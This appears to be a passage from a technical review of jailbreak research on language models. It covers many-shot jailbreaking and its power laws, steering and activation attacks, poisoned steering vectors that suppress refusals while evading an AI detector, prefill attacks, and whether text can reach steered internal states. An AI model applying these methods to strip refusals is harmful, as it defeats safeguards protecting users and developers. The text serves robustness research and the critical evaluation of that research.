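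The formula has no term for an interaction between steering and examples, and its good fit suggests that their effects add. This would be expected if a vector and a text both pushed the state along the same direction, but it could also happen if they changed the state in different ways, because the log-odds describe only the final answer. In a side experiment, Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy steering vector with examples already in the prompt and scaled it to its original length. The new vector steered less than the old one, and its direction had changed sharply after the first example. They found this counter-intuitive and left it unexplained. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the evidence adds up along a single fixed direction.

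### Attacks made of many examples

The persona questions are a mild version of a known attack. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that this worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and three other models. Against Claude 2.0, it failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On one set of harmful requests, its effectiveness had not levelled off at the longest prompts tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

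They also found a regular pattern. If P is the probability of the harmful answer and n the number of examples, the average of −log P follows a power law:

−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

(This α is the exponent of their curve, not the α in the belief formula.) Ordinary tasks such as trivia questions gave curves of the same form, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B. When Anil and colleagues trained models to resist, even on examples of the attack itself, C rose but the exponent hardly changed. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes such fine-tuning as delaying the attack, since the models still gave harmful answers when the prompt contained more examples.

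Under both the power law and the belief formula, evidence accumulates and training mostly moves the starting point. Beyond the crossover, however, −log P shrinks much faster under the belief formula than under any power law. In the illustrative case, going from 100 to 400 examples divides −log P by more than 20,000 under the belief formula, while a power law with an exponent of 1 would divide it by 4. The persona experiments stopped at 128 examples, where most probabilities were already close to 1, so they can't show which curve is right for longer prompts.

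Later models did better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tried the attack with 32 to 256 examples. With 256, it succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of examples. Success rates against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also about 10%, though attacks that escalate gradually over several turns did far better against both. The small open models remained weak. Qwen2.5-7B went from 22% to 39.5% as the examples increased, while Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5%. (The paper gives this last figure for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.)

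All of these models had successors by late 2026, so the figures indicate the trend but not how current products perform. They also don't show what caused the improvement. Anthropic had put mitigations in place and briefed other developers before publishing, so a low success rate may be due as much to filters around a model as to the model's own resistance.

### Whether the examples work as evidence

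If the examples work by supplying evidence, their content should matter, and Anil and colleagues found that it did. Examples only about discrimination did not elicit deceptive content, but a varied mix of other topics worked about as well as examples of deception. In the linear model's terms, the narrow examples had poor input coupling to the behaviour the attacker wanted.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with several kinds of material and sent 50 clearly harmful requests to Llama and Qwen models. The success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt. Neither changing the topic nor packing four or sixteen times as many examples into the same length changed the overall pattern much. In the Llama models, harmful questions and answers worked no better than harmless ones,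 a single exchange repeated over and over, or meaningless filler. As prompts got longer, the success rate peaked early, fell, and recovered near the maximum length.

A running total of evidence for harmful behaviour can't explain this. Harmless exchanges also show an assistant answering every question, so they might count as evidence for something broader, such as the general tendency to respond that Kim and colleagues suggest. But meaningless prose contains no such evidence. It seems more likely that length itself weakens safety behaviour in these models, and an attack that relies on length doesn't need to push the model's state in any particular direction.

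However, Kim and colleagues' prompts also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, and with a neutral instruction the models mostly resisted until the prompt was very long. They also counted successful attacks, whereas the power laws describe the probability of a given harmful answer, which can rise steadily while the model continues to refuse. And in the one base model they tried, Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, harmful examples did work better than harmless ones. So language models may accumulate evidence by default, and instruction tuning may then suppress or distort this. The case for accumulation is still good for the persona questions, which need only a one-word answer, but it is much weaker for real harmful requests.

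### A hidden state that drifts with each example

Chen and colleagues looked for accumulation in the hidden state itself, rather than in behavioural measures such as success rates and answer probabilities. They took a harmful request that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both refuse on its own, put it after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples, and recorded the hidden state at the final token.

To show the movement, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the states for harmful and harmless prompts that contained no attack, and used the top two directions as the axes of a plot. The request's state lay among those of the harmful prompts after one example and entirely among those of the harmless prompts after 16. The states for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in between, in order and nearly on a straight line.

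Chen and colleagues fixed the axes before they looked at the attack, so the orderly path is not an artefact of fitting the map to it. The path shows that, within this plane, successive examples push the state in much the same direction, as the accumulation view predicts. It does not show that each example moves the state equally far. The number of examples doubles from each point to the next, so even evenly spaced points would mean that later examples move the state less. The map also leaves out thousands of dimensions (4,094 of 4,096 for Llama), and the state may be moving just as far in some of them.

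The map also doesn't show that the movement causes compliance. After 16 examples, Qwen's states were entirely on the harmless side. But in the attack tests, which covered many requests, Qwen complied less than 40% of the time even with 256 examples, so reaching the harmless region doesn't seem to be enough. A direct test would be to push the state along the same path without any examples in the prompt and check whether the model complies.

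Related work on Llama-3.1-8B shows why such a test is necessary. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked the model to rate short stories for happiness, sadness and four other emotions after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the activations in layer 9 alone, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers pushed the state along a probe's direction in a single layer, the ratings barely changed, because later layers cancelled the push. They had to push in seven layers at once to change the ratings. A vector made from the difference between average activations did work in a single layer. So one direction can track a behaviour closely and still be poor at steering it, while another direction for the same concept works well.

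Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which reading N harmful examples changes the activations as if someone had trained the model on them. Their derivation doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the examples act like a small training step and then calculates how far such a step would move the activations. The step, as written, also averages over the N examples. If the examples are similar, the predicted displacement stays about the same size however many there are, which doesn't fit the drift the theory is supposed to explain.

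### Accumulated context and slow directions

Even when examples clearly add up, a slow direction isn't necessarily the cause. The review classifiers needed one because they couldn't go back to earlier words, whereas a transformer can do so through its cache of keys and values. When the harmful request arrives, the attention layers can read all 256 examples and combine them without having kept a running total. The model then behaves as if it had accumulated evidence, but it doesn't need an eigenvalue close to one.

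Anil and colleagues give some support to this explanation. They analysed simplified models of induction heads, attention heads that look for earlier text resembling the current text and copy what came next. Two different mechanisms of this kind produced power laws like those in the attack data.

The shape of the curve also counts against a single slow mode. Suppose each example pushes the mode by the same amount, and the mode decays a little before the next example. To match √N at both 16 and 64 examples, the mode must lose about 4% of its displacement per example. Its total can then never exceed 9, but √N reaches 16 at 256 examples. A power law with an exponent between 0 and 1 never levels off. Many slow modes with very different time constants could together approximate a power law, so the curve alone doesn't rule out slow directions.

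The order of the examples is also evidence, because a decaying mode gives more weight to recent inputs, whereas the belief formula counts examples regardless of order. Chen and colleagues found that inserting one example of a refusal at the start of an attack on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the success rate from 63.5% to 58%, while inserting the same example in the middle lowered it to 42.5%. This is consistent with a decaying mode, but attention that favours nearby text would have the same effect.

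Both processes may be at work. When the model reads the twentieth example, its activations already reflect the first nineteen, and the keys and values it stores may include a partial summary of them. Neither the persona experiments nor the drift measurements can separate the effect of such a summary from that of rereading, because in both the final question came straight after the last example. An experiment could separate them by putting neutral text between the examples and the question, then preventing the question from attending to the examples. Any remaining effect would have to come through the neutral text.

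If the model rereads the examples, their influence needn't fade while they stay in the context, but it ends when the service deletes them. If later tokens instead carry a running total of that influence, deleting the examples doesn't remove it, because the later text and its cached vectors already reflect them. Mamba would allow a more direct experiment than any transformer because it has no cache of earlier tokens to reread, so any influence the examples have on its answer must have survived in its fixed-size memory.

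## The view that amplification gives attackers the cheap routes

A many-shot attack needs dozens or hundreds of examples because each one changes the model's internal state so little. On the amplification view, an attacker can do without most of them, because the network magnifies some changes so much that a single one may be enough. That change can fade quickly, as long as it affects the output first.

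Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, made an early version of this argument about image classifiers, treating the layers as steps in time. Kent searched for tiny changes to food photographs that would disturb the output of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, as much as possible. These changes grew about 747-fold through the network, or roughly 45% per layer. At the same rate per layer, they would grow more than 10²⁴-fold in the 152-layer ResNet152, but that network amplified attacks only 8% more than ResNet18. Part of the 747-fold growth also comes from the measure, which averages the change over all the numbers in a layer. A classifier's output has far fewer numbers than a photograph, so the total change grew much less.

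### One push and a hundred tokens of output

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, tested how much text an attacker can dictate by changing a few activations. Fort gave small language models a sequence of random tokens and added a vector to the activations of the first a tokens, just before the first transformer layer. An optimiser adjusted the vector to make the model continue with a particular sequence of t tokens, also random. Let t_max be the target length at which the model gets half of the target tokens right. It grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

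t_max = κa

| Model | Numbers per activation vector (d) | Output tokens per attacked token (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 |

In the two largest models, changing the activations of a single token gives considerable but inexact control over more than 100 later tokens. Fort scored each target token with the correct earlier tokens in place, and even then half the tokens are wrong at t_max. In real generation, the text would diverge from the target at the first error.

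Fort explains the law by counting bits. The attacker sets d numbers of 16 bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits, about 15.6 for these models. If it takes χ bits of input to settle one bit of output, then κ = 16d/(χ log₂V). Across the Pythia models, χ stayed between 15 and 25. Other tests were consistent with this count. When one vector had to work on eight different texts at once in Pythia-1.4B, it controlled about 17 tokens in each, or about 136 in total, compared with 124 for a single text.

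The same count makes the law weaker evidence for amplification than it looks. In Pythia-70M, an attacker who could only replace tokens needed about 12 of them to force one chosen token and 33 to force four. That gives an average multiplier of about 0.12, 200 times lower than for activations. But a token carries only 15.6 bits, while an activation vector in this model holds 8,192. Per bit, tokens did better, since about 8 bits of input controlled one bit of output, against 22 for activations. (Fort searched for the replacements one token at a time, so a better search might find stronger token attacks.) The activation attack's advantage therefore comes from how many values the attacker can set. Fort also put no limit on the size of the changes, so the results don't measure how much a small push grows.

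They do show that an attacker with access to the activations doesn't need a long series of pushes. The attack also doesn't have to be next to its target. In Pythia-70M, κ held steady with up to about 100 tokens between the two, then declined with the logarithm of the distance. An attack can work at a distance without a slow direction, because later tokens can still attend to the altered token through the cache.

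### How the layers magnify a push

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) give more direct evidence of amplification. They calculated the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Multiplying the Jacobians together gives a matrix that converts a small push before the first layer into its effect after the last.

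The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular pushes. Unlike eigenvalues, they compare the size of a push before and after even if its direction has changed. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised them in an effective rank:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank of the full pass was about 7. A matrix that stretched seven directions equally and reduced all others to zero would have an effective rank of 7. OLMo's effective rank was above 300 before training and far lower afterwards, so training produces this concentration.

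The researchers then tested whether non-normality was responsible. They used a Schur decomposition, J = Q(Λ + N)Q*, to split each layer's average Jacobian into two parts. Here Q is a change of coordinates that preserves lengths, Λ holds the eigenvalues, and N holds the one-way influence of some coordinates on others. In the earlier two-coordinate example, Λ contains the two decay factors of 0.5, and N contains the factor of 10 that made a small push grow. Changing only N does not affect the eigenvalues.

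| Model | Effective rank without N | As trained | With N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

As N increased, the overall size of the combined matrix also rose by several orders of magnitude. The arrangement of the numbers in N matters too. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced them with random numbers of the same total size, Llama's effective rank rose from 7 to 216.

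This is good evidence that amplification is the mechanism in layer time. Every version of the network has the same eigenvalues at each layer, and so the same time constants, but the versions differ greatly in how large their response to a push is and how few directions dominate it. An attacker who can compute the Jacobians can search for those directions directly.

However, the effective rank compares directions with one another, so a low value doesn't prove that the other directions fade. A matrix that stretches one direction 1,000-fold and leaves the other 4,095 at their original size has an effective rank of 1.06, although those 4,095 directions are marginally stable. Fernando and Guitchounts write that only about seven of Llama's directions "survive end-to-end", but it would be safer to say that about seven dominate, since slow directions could exist alongside them.

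The growth is also only partly non-normal. In Llama's middle layers, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues are larger than one, so some directions would grow even without N. The matrices are also averages over 1,000 passages, whereas an attack acts on one prompt. Skifstad and colleagues found similarity between prompts, which makes this less of a problem, but nobody has used these directions in an attack.

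Farid measured the total growth of a push in two small Pythia models, with 16 tokens of context. The most amplified push grew about 200-fold between the first layer and the last before training, and roughly 1,000-fold after training. The residual stream can also lengthen from layer to layer, so the growth relative to the stream may be smaller. If each layer's most stretched direction fed into the most stretched direction of the next, the total growth in Pythia-70M would exceed 100 million-fold. Training made every layer stretch pushes more, but it also made these directions line up less well. As with Kent's image classifiers, one can't estimate an attacker's gain by multiplying the gains of the layers.

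### Growth from one token to the next

A push has to affect more than one token to change a whole reply. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random vectors to the embeddings of a prompt and had a language model reason step by step from each version. The runs diverged in intermittent jumps. Within the layers, attention and the feed-forward blocks expanded small differences, while normalisation and the residual connections restrained them.

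The jumps probably happen because a small difference doesn't show in the text until it changes which token the model outputs. After that, the two runs continue from different texts, so everything that follows can differ. The perturbations were random, so the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to them but not that an attacker could choose the resulting text.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines a version of generation without this sudden choice. The model receives the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. A small change in the model's scores moves this average a long way when several tokens with very different embeddings are about equally likely, but barely moves it when one token has nearly all the probability. In the paper's measurements, most of the growth that steering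 adds comes from this last stage, where the scores determine the average, and less comes from the layers before it.

The gain over tokens therefore depends on when the push arrives. Farid gives an example of very low gain. When GPT-2 small always picked the most likely token, it fell into a repetition loop on 37 of 40 prompts. With each repetition, the gap between the scores of the repeated token and the next-highest-scoring token grew, until it levelled off. A push that doesn't close this gap doesn't change the text.

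An attacker needs the least steering when the model is near a tie, such as when refusal and compliance are about equally likely. Safety training makes such ties rare, but the earlier belief formula suggests that accumulated evidence could bring a model close to one, where a small push could decide the outcome. In the formula's illustrative example, the same amount of steering had far more effect after 16 examples than after none. Farid lists the rate at which a push grows over generated tokens in ordinary use as unmeasured.

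### High gain without control

An attacker usually wants a particular change in behaviour, and the directions with the highest gain may not provide it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started from ordinary steering vectors, made from differences between average activations. Then they calculated the matrix of second derivatives of a loss L, which was low when the model gave a high probability to a suitable first word, such as one that opens a refusal. Its main part is

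α² · average of JᵀMJ

where α is the steering strength, J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the model's output scores, and M describes how the loss curves as those scores change. The 15 directions with the strongest curvature, which they call sharp, are therefore mostly directions that the later layers amplify.

Sharp directions made up 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length, but in Llama-3.1-8B, removing them reduced the shift in next-token probabilities by a factor of 3 to 4. In Mistral-7B, the shift grew 3.8-fold over 100 generated tokens with the full vector and 2.5-fold with the sharp part removed. This growth could be amplification over tokens, but adding the vector again at every token could also produce some of it.

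The evidence so far fits the amplification view well, but the sharp part mostly hindered steering. Removing it improved steering in all 25 tests with longer generated text. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector meant to strengthen refusals lowered the refusal rate from 78% to as little as 36%. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%.

Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs. Random directions also had "reversal" rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, which makes this result less striking. The measure counts an input as reversed whenever the unwanted first word is more likely than the wanted one, which may be true before any steering.

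Their jailbreak test is more informative. They reversed the refusal vectors to suppress refusals and sent harmful requests to Qwen and Llama. The sharp part alone was the least effective. Qwen complied fully with 2% of requests and gave incoherent partial answers to another 40%, while Llama refused everything. The vector without its sharp part was the most effective. Qwen failed to refuse 80% of requests and Llama 40%, compared with 68% and 33% for the full vector.

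These results count against the simplest form of the amplification view, in which an attacker looks only for the directions with the greatest effect on the output. Those directions could make a model produce nonsense, but an attacker who wants useful answers to harmful requests needs a direction that changes how the model responds to such requests and leaves the rest of the computation intact. That direction may have only moderate gain.

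### A poisoned steering vector

Direction also matters more than size in an attack on shared steering vectors. Users can download ready-made vectors for open-weight models, along with the texts used to compute them. A vector for answers in Spanish, for example, is the average activation for prompts that ask for Spanish minus the average for the same prompts without that request. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that an attacker can edit these texts so that the resulting vector works as advertised but also suppresses refusals.

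The attack changed 4% to 6% of the tokens, mostly to near-synonyms. The attacker chooses the changes to turn the vector towards a direction that weakens refusal. This direction can be found using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. A user who recomputes the vector from the published texts gets the same result as the attacker, so checking the arithmetic doesn't expose the attack.

The researchers tested vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text on both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which made eight cases. With the poisoned vectors, 20% to 55% of harmful requests succeeded. With clean vectors at the same strength, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight cases. On harmless prompts, the poisoned vectors produced the advertised behaviour about as often as the clean ones, differing by at most 11 percentage points. Another AI model, asked to look for harmful or manipulated texts,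 flagged only 1.8% of the poisoned texts.

In seven cases the poisoned vector was between 4% shorter and 20% longer than the clean one, so greater length can't explain the attack. Its direction changed much more. Its cosine (0 for perpendicular vectors, 1 for parallel ones) with the refusal-weakening direction rose from 0.10 or less to between 0.22 and 0.59. Removing the component along that direction eliminated about 82% of the added attack success.

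This attack doesn't fit neatly into either view. Its many small edits add up in a set of texts, before the victim's model processes anything. In the main experiments, the victim then adds the finished vector at one layer while the model reads the prompt, and the model writes its reply without further steering. This changes the whole reply, so the attack doesn't need gradual accumulation in the model's state. But nobody measured how much the later layers amplified the vector, which the victim also multiplies by 2 to 4 before adding it. Steering throughout the reply can make up for some of the strength lost by using a smaller vector. At half the original strength, Gemma's poisoned Spanish vector still succeeded on 43% of harmful requests when the researchers added it at every token of the reply as well.

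### Persistence and access

Someone who holds the accumulation view can accept all of these results and still object that gain within one forward pass doesn't determine what survives into later turns. The push in the two-coordinate example, for instance, soon faded. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated their Jacobians for one token at a time, with no cache and no other tokens to attend to, so their results can't show whether a push lasts over token time or turn time. Fort found effects across more than 1,000 tokens, but the altered activations stayed in place throughout. They wouldn't stay in place if a service rebuilt its cache from the text between turns.

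This objection matters most for attacks that have to last. Many attackers need only one harmful reply, so a push that fades after producing it has still succeeded. The reply also stays in the conversation as text. The effect of a poisoned steering vector doesn't need to persist either, because the victim adds the vector again with every prompt.

Most of these attacks also require white-box access. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that removing refusal-related directions from a steering vector made a model comply with more harmful requests, but it calls the resulting attack surface narrow. An attacker would need to read the activations, have a set of safety-labelled examples and intervene while the model runs. Anyone with that access and data could remove the safety behaviour more directly by fine-tuning the model.

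That is a good reply to the steering experiments on open-weight models, where the attacker and the user are the same person, but it is weaker when they are different people. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attacker needs white-box access to a public copy of the model, but never touches the victim's copy. Fort points out that some systems insert images or retrieved documents into the model as activations, without turning them into tokens first. An attacker who controls those images or documents can partly influence the activations, though the encoder that produces them limits which vectors are possible.

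Small changes to text alone can also have large effects. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tried to turn steered models away from the behaviour that the steering favoured by making small edits to yes-or-no questions that roughly preserved their meaning. The edits succeeded 45% to 95% of the time across three models and four tests of different traits. They might have changed the answers of unsteered models too, and the search for them relied on the models' answer probabilities, which many services don't reveal. Le and Le also didn't test whether the edits worked by pushing the state along highly amplified directions. Almost all the gains in this section come from vectors that an experimenter was free to choose, so they don't show whether text can produce the same states.

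## The view that text cannot reach what direct steering reaches

Direct steering can add any vector to a model's activations, whereas each prompt produces one set of activations. Sceptics argue that steering therefore puts the model into states that no prompt can produce, and that its behaviour there is weak evidence of what a text-only attacker could do. One group of them has written a proof of this view and tested it on three small models.

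### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of possible prompts is countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one activation vector at a given layer and token position, so the vectors that text can produce are also countable. They are scattered points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they leave out almost all of it.

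Different prompts also lead to different points. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, two different prompts give different activations at their last token. The exceptions are settings of the model's weights that together take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The proof uses the squared distance between the two activations, as a function of the weights. For standard transformers this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set without volume. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. Randomly chosen initial weights avoid the exceptions with probability one, and a finite number of gradient-descent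 steps doesn't move them there.

Suppose we add a random vector v to the activation r(s) of a prompt s. The result matches the activation of another prompt s′ only if v equals r(s′) − r(s). There are countably many pairs of prompts, so only countably many vectors produce a match, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The sceptics' theorem for random vectors covers the harder case where adding the same vector at every token position also changes the later computation.

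Most steering vectors used in practice are not random but are the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts. If each set contained a single prompt, the theorem would fail, because v would equal r(s′) − r(s) and adding it to r(s) would give r(s′). With several prompts in each set, the averages usually don't equal the activation of any prompt. The vector is still an analytic function of the weights, so the proof again needs only one setting of the weights without a match. The proof assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. Prompts for chat models break the second condition because they all begin with the same formatting tokens, but the proof seems to need only a weaker condition.

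An adversary could also choose v so that the steered activation at one token equals the activation from some other prompt. By the last theorem, if v stays fixed, the match almost surely ends at the next token, because matching the other prompt there would require a different vector. An adversary who could pick a new vector at every token could match another prompt's activations throughout.

All of these results treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries 17 bits. Prompts of 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible activation vectors, so some of them must produce exactly the same vector. Such matches are evidently rare, since Nikolaou and colleagues found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000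 prompts. But on real hardware, the theorems can't strictly rule out a prompt that matches a given steered activation.

### The tests on three models

The sceptics tested their claim on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

They looked for matching prompts with SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues designed to recover a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 small without error.

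With ordinary activations, the distance to the best-matching token was close to zero and SipIt recovered every prompt. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt in all three models, because no token in the vocabulary was a close match. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as usual.

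This is weaker evidence than it seems. At the first token, the distance between the steered activation and the original one is the length of the added vector, so the test shows only that the vector is long and doesn't lead to some other token. The test also covers only prompts of the original length, but text attacks usually add text.

The second test allowed for that. The researchers put between 1 and 64 many-shot examples in front of a test request, and measured how far the activations were from those that steering produced on the same tokens. If the examples worked like steering, the distance should have shrunk. In Llama it was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, although the model refused less often with 32 or 64. In Qwen and Gemma the distance didn't shrink either, though it rose only slightly. (The researchers counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained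 no standard refusal phrase. Their sample Llama replies for 32 and 64 examples avoid refusing but don't answer the request.)

But the total distance combines movement along the steering direction with every other change that a long prompt makes. Suppose steering moves the state by 5 units, and a set of examples moves it by 4 units in the same direction and 6 units at right angles to it. The examples have covered 80% of the distance along the steering direction, but the state is now √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1, units from the steered state, compared with 5 at the start. The drift that Chen and colleagues saw in larger models could look like this, since they followed it in only two dimensions.

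It also matters where one measures. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated an instruction in the prompt as if it were an intervention on the activations. They recorded how the instruction changed the activations on a fixed reply and compared this with the change that a steering method made. Their error measure is

‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

The error equals 1 without steering. Steering Llama-3.2-3B in one layer raised the error above 1 in that layer, so it had moved the state further from the prompted one. In later layers the error fell below 1, which means the state was closer to the prompted one than it would have been without steering. The sceptics compared activations at the layer where they steered, so their measurements could have missed a similar convergence in later layers.

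### How close is close enough

The theorems apply to any non-zero vector, including one a billionth as long as a typical activation. Adding a vector that small puts the model in a state that text cannot produce, but almost always has no observable effect. So the fact that text cannot produce a state is not evidence that it cannot produce the same behaviour. Similarly, no fraction equals √2, but 1393/985 is within a millionth of it.

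A more useful question includes a tolerance. Let r* be a steered activation, and let r(p) be the activation that prompt p produces without steering. With at most k tokens, the closest that text can come is

Dₖ = the minimum of ‖r(p) − r*‖ over all prompts p of at most k tokens

The steered activation is reachable within ε if Dₖ ≤ ε. Allowing more tokens can only reduce Dₖ or leave it unchanged.

| Kind of reachability | What some prompt of at most k tokens must do | Verdict |
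|---|---|---|
| Exact | Produce r* itself | Almost surely impossible |
| Within ε | Produce an activation no more than ε from r* | Depends on ε, k and the vector |
| Behavioural | Make the model behave as it does when steered | Often possible, but not always |

The theorems show that Dₖ is greater than zero but give no idea of its size. The sceptics leave closeness to future work.

Whether text counts as reaching a steered state can depend on the tolerance ε. Among the 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared, the two closest activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.129 apart, so with a smaller ε, none of those prompts would count as reaching another's state. If ε is larger than the length of the steering vector, the original prompt already counts as reaching the steered state, although the model still refuses it. A sensible tolerance lies between these limits.

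Heyman and Vandeputte gave the model different instructions that asked for the same trait and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. That distance is a natural standard for how close a match needs to be. They also trained an intervention to imitate prompting. It added a small push in every layer, with a strength that varied from token to token. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, this intervention came closer to the prompted activations than an equivalent instruction did. By that standard, a prompt reaches these steered states, though the match isn't exact. But Heyman and Vandeputte trained the intervention to stay near a prompt's activations, so we can infer little from the result about vectors built without that aim.

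Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so a prompt and a steering vector are unlikely to match closely over a whole reply.

Using the same tolerance for all directions is also crude, because the later layers amplify some differences and suppress others. A prompt could produce a state that is far from the steered state only in directions that don't affect the output, or one that is slightly off in a direction that determines the output. It would be better to measure the error by its effect on the model's later outputs, though this makes the question nearly one about behaviour.

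### The same behaviour from another state

Attackers don't need a particular internal state if another one produces the same reply. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large families of different steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour, so behaviour doesn't identify the state even when steering is the only method used. The log-odds formula for examples and steering also describes behaviour, so it can hold even if examples and steering leave the model in different states.

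One example comes from the sceptics, who compared steering with a simple attack that forces the model's reply to begin as if it had already agreed to help. This attack needs a service that lets the user write the start of the reply, but no access to the activations. Over 572 harmful requests, again judged by refusal phrases, the forced opening succeeded 77% to 99.7% of the time in six ordinary models, and steering 98% to 100%. The two attacks can't produce the same activations throughout, because steering also changes the activations at the request's tokens, which the model processes before the forced opening.

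A seventh model gave the opposite result. Its developers had used latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while something disturbs its activations. Steering succeeded against it 91% of the time, but the forced opening never did. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view, since the steering result would have greatly overestimated the text attack's success. However, the evidence comes from one model and one text attack, and a better attack might have worked.

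For many behaviours, text is the stronger tool. Heyman and Vandeputte tried to make three models evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and scored how strongly each trait showed. At equal coherence, ordinary difference-of-means steering in one layer scored 29 out of 100 in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 92 for an instruction in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 30 and 96. Only their more elaborate interventions matched or beat prompting. An auditor who relied on the simple vector would have underestimated what a user could do with one sentence. Researchers have also optimised text to imitate some internal interventions.

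So steering can overestimate or underestimate what text can do. The sceptics are right that success with a vector doesn't show that a text attack exists, and they sensibly recommend reporting the two separately. But their theorems don't show that a text attack is unlikely to exist.

### What a limited number of tokens can do

A different approach starts from the text and asks what it can reach. In an early attempt, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, proved a limit for a single self-attention layer. Some of the tokens are fixed, and the attacker controls k others. At a given fixed token, the layer's output is a weighted average:

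(g·y₀ + c·w) / (g + c)

Here y₀ is the output without the attacker's tokens, and w is the average contribution of those tokens. Before normalisation, the total attention weight is g on the fixed tokens and c on the attacker's tokens.

Suppose the attacker wants an output y*. Any part of y₀ perpendicular to y* has to disappear, so the attacker's tokens must cancel it. But if their vectors have length at most M, each gets a weight of at most e^α, where α is the highest attention score possible, and contributes a vector no longer than σM, where σ is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. Together they can cancel at most k·e^α·σM. The target is therefore unreachable if

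‖perpendicular part of y₀‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α σM / g

If the perpendicular part has length 3 and γ is 0.2, for example, no prompt of fewer than 15 tokens can reach the target. The bound is similar to the Gramian for a linear system, but it counts tokens instead of energy and can only show that a target is out of reach. It assumes that the attacker can use any vectors up to length M, not just those of real tokens, and that each gets the maximum attention, so it is probably loose. It also doesn't extend to a stack of layers.

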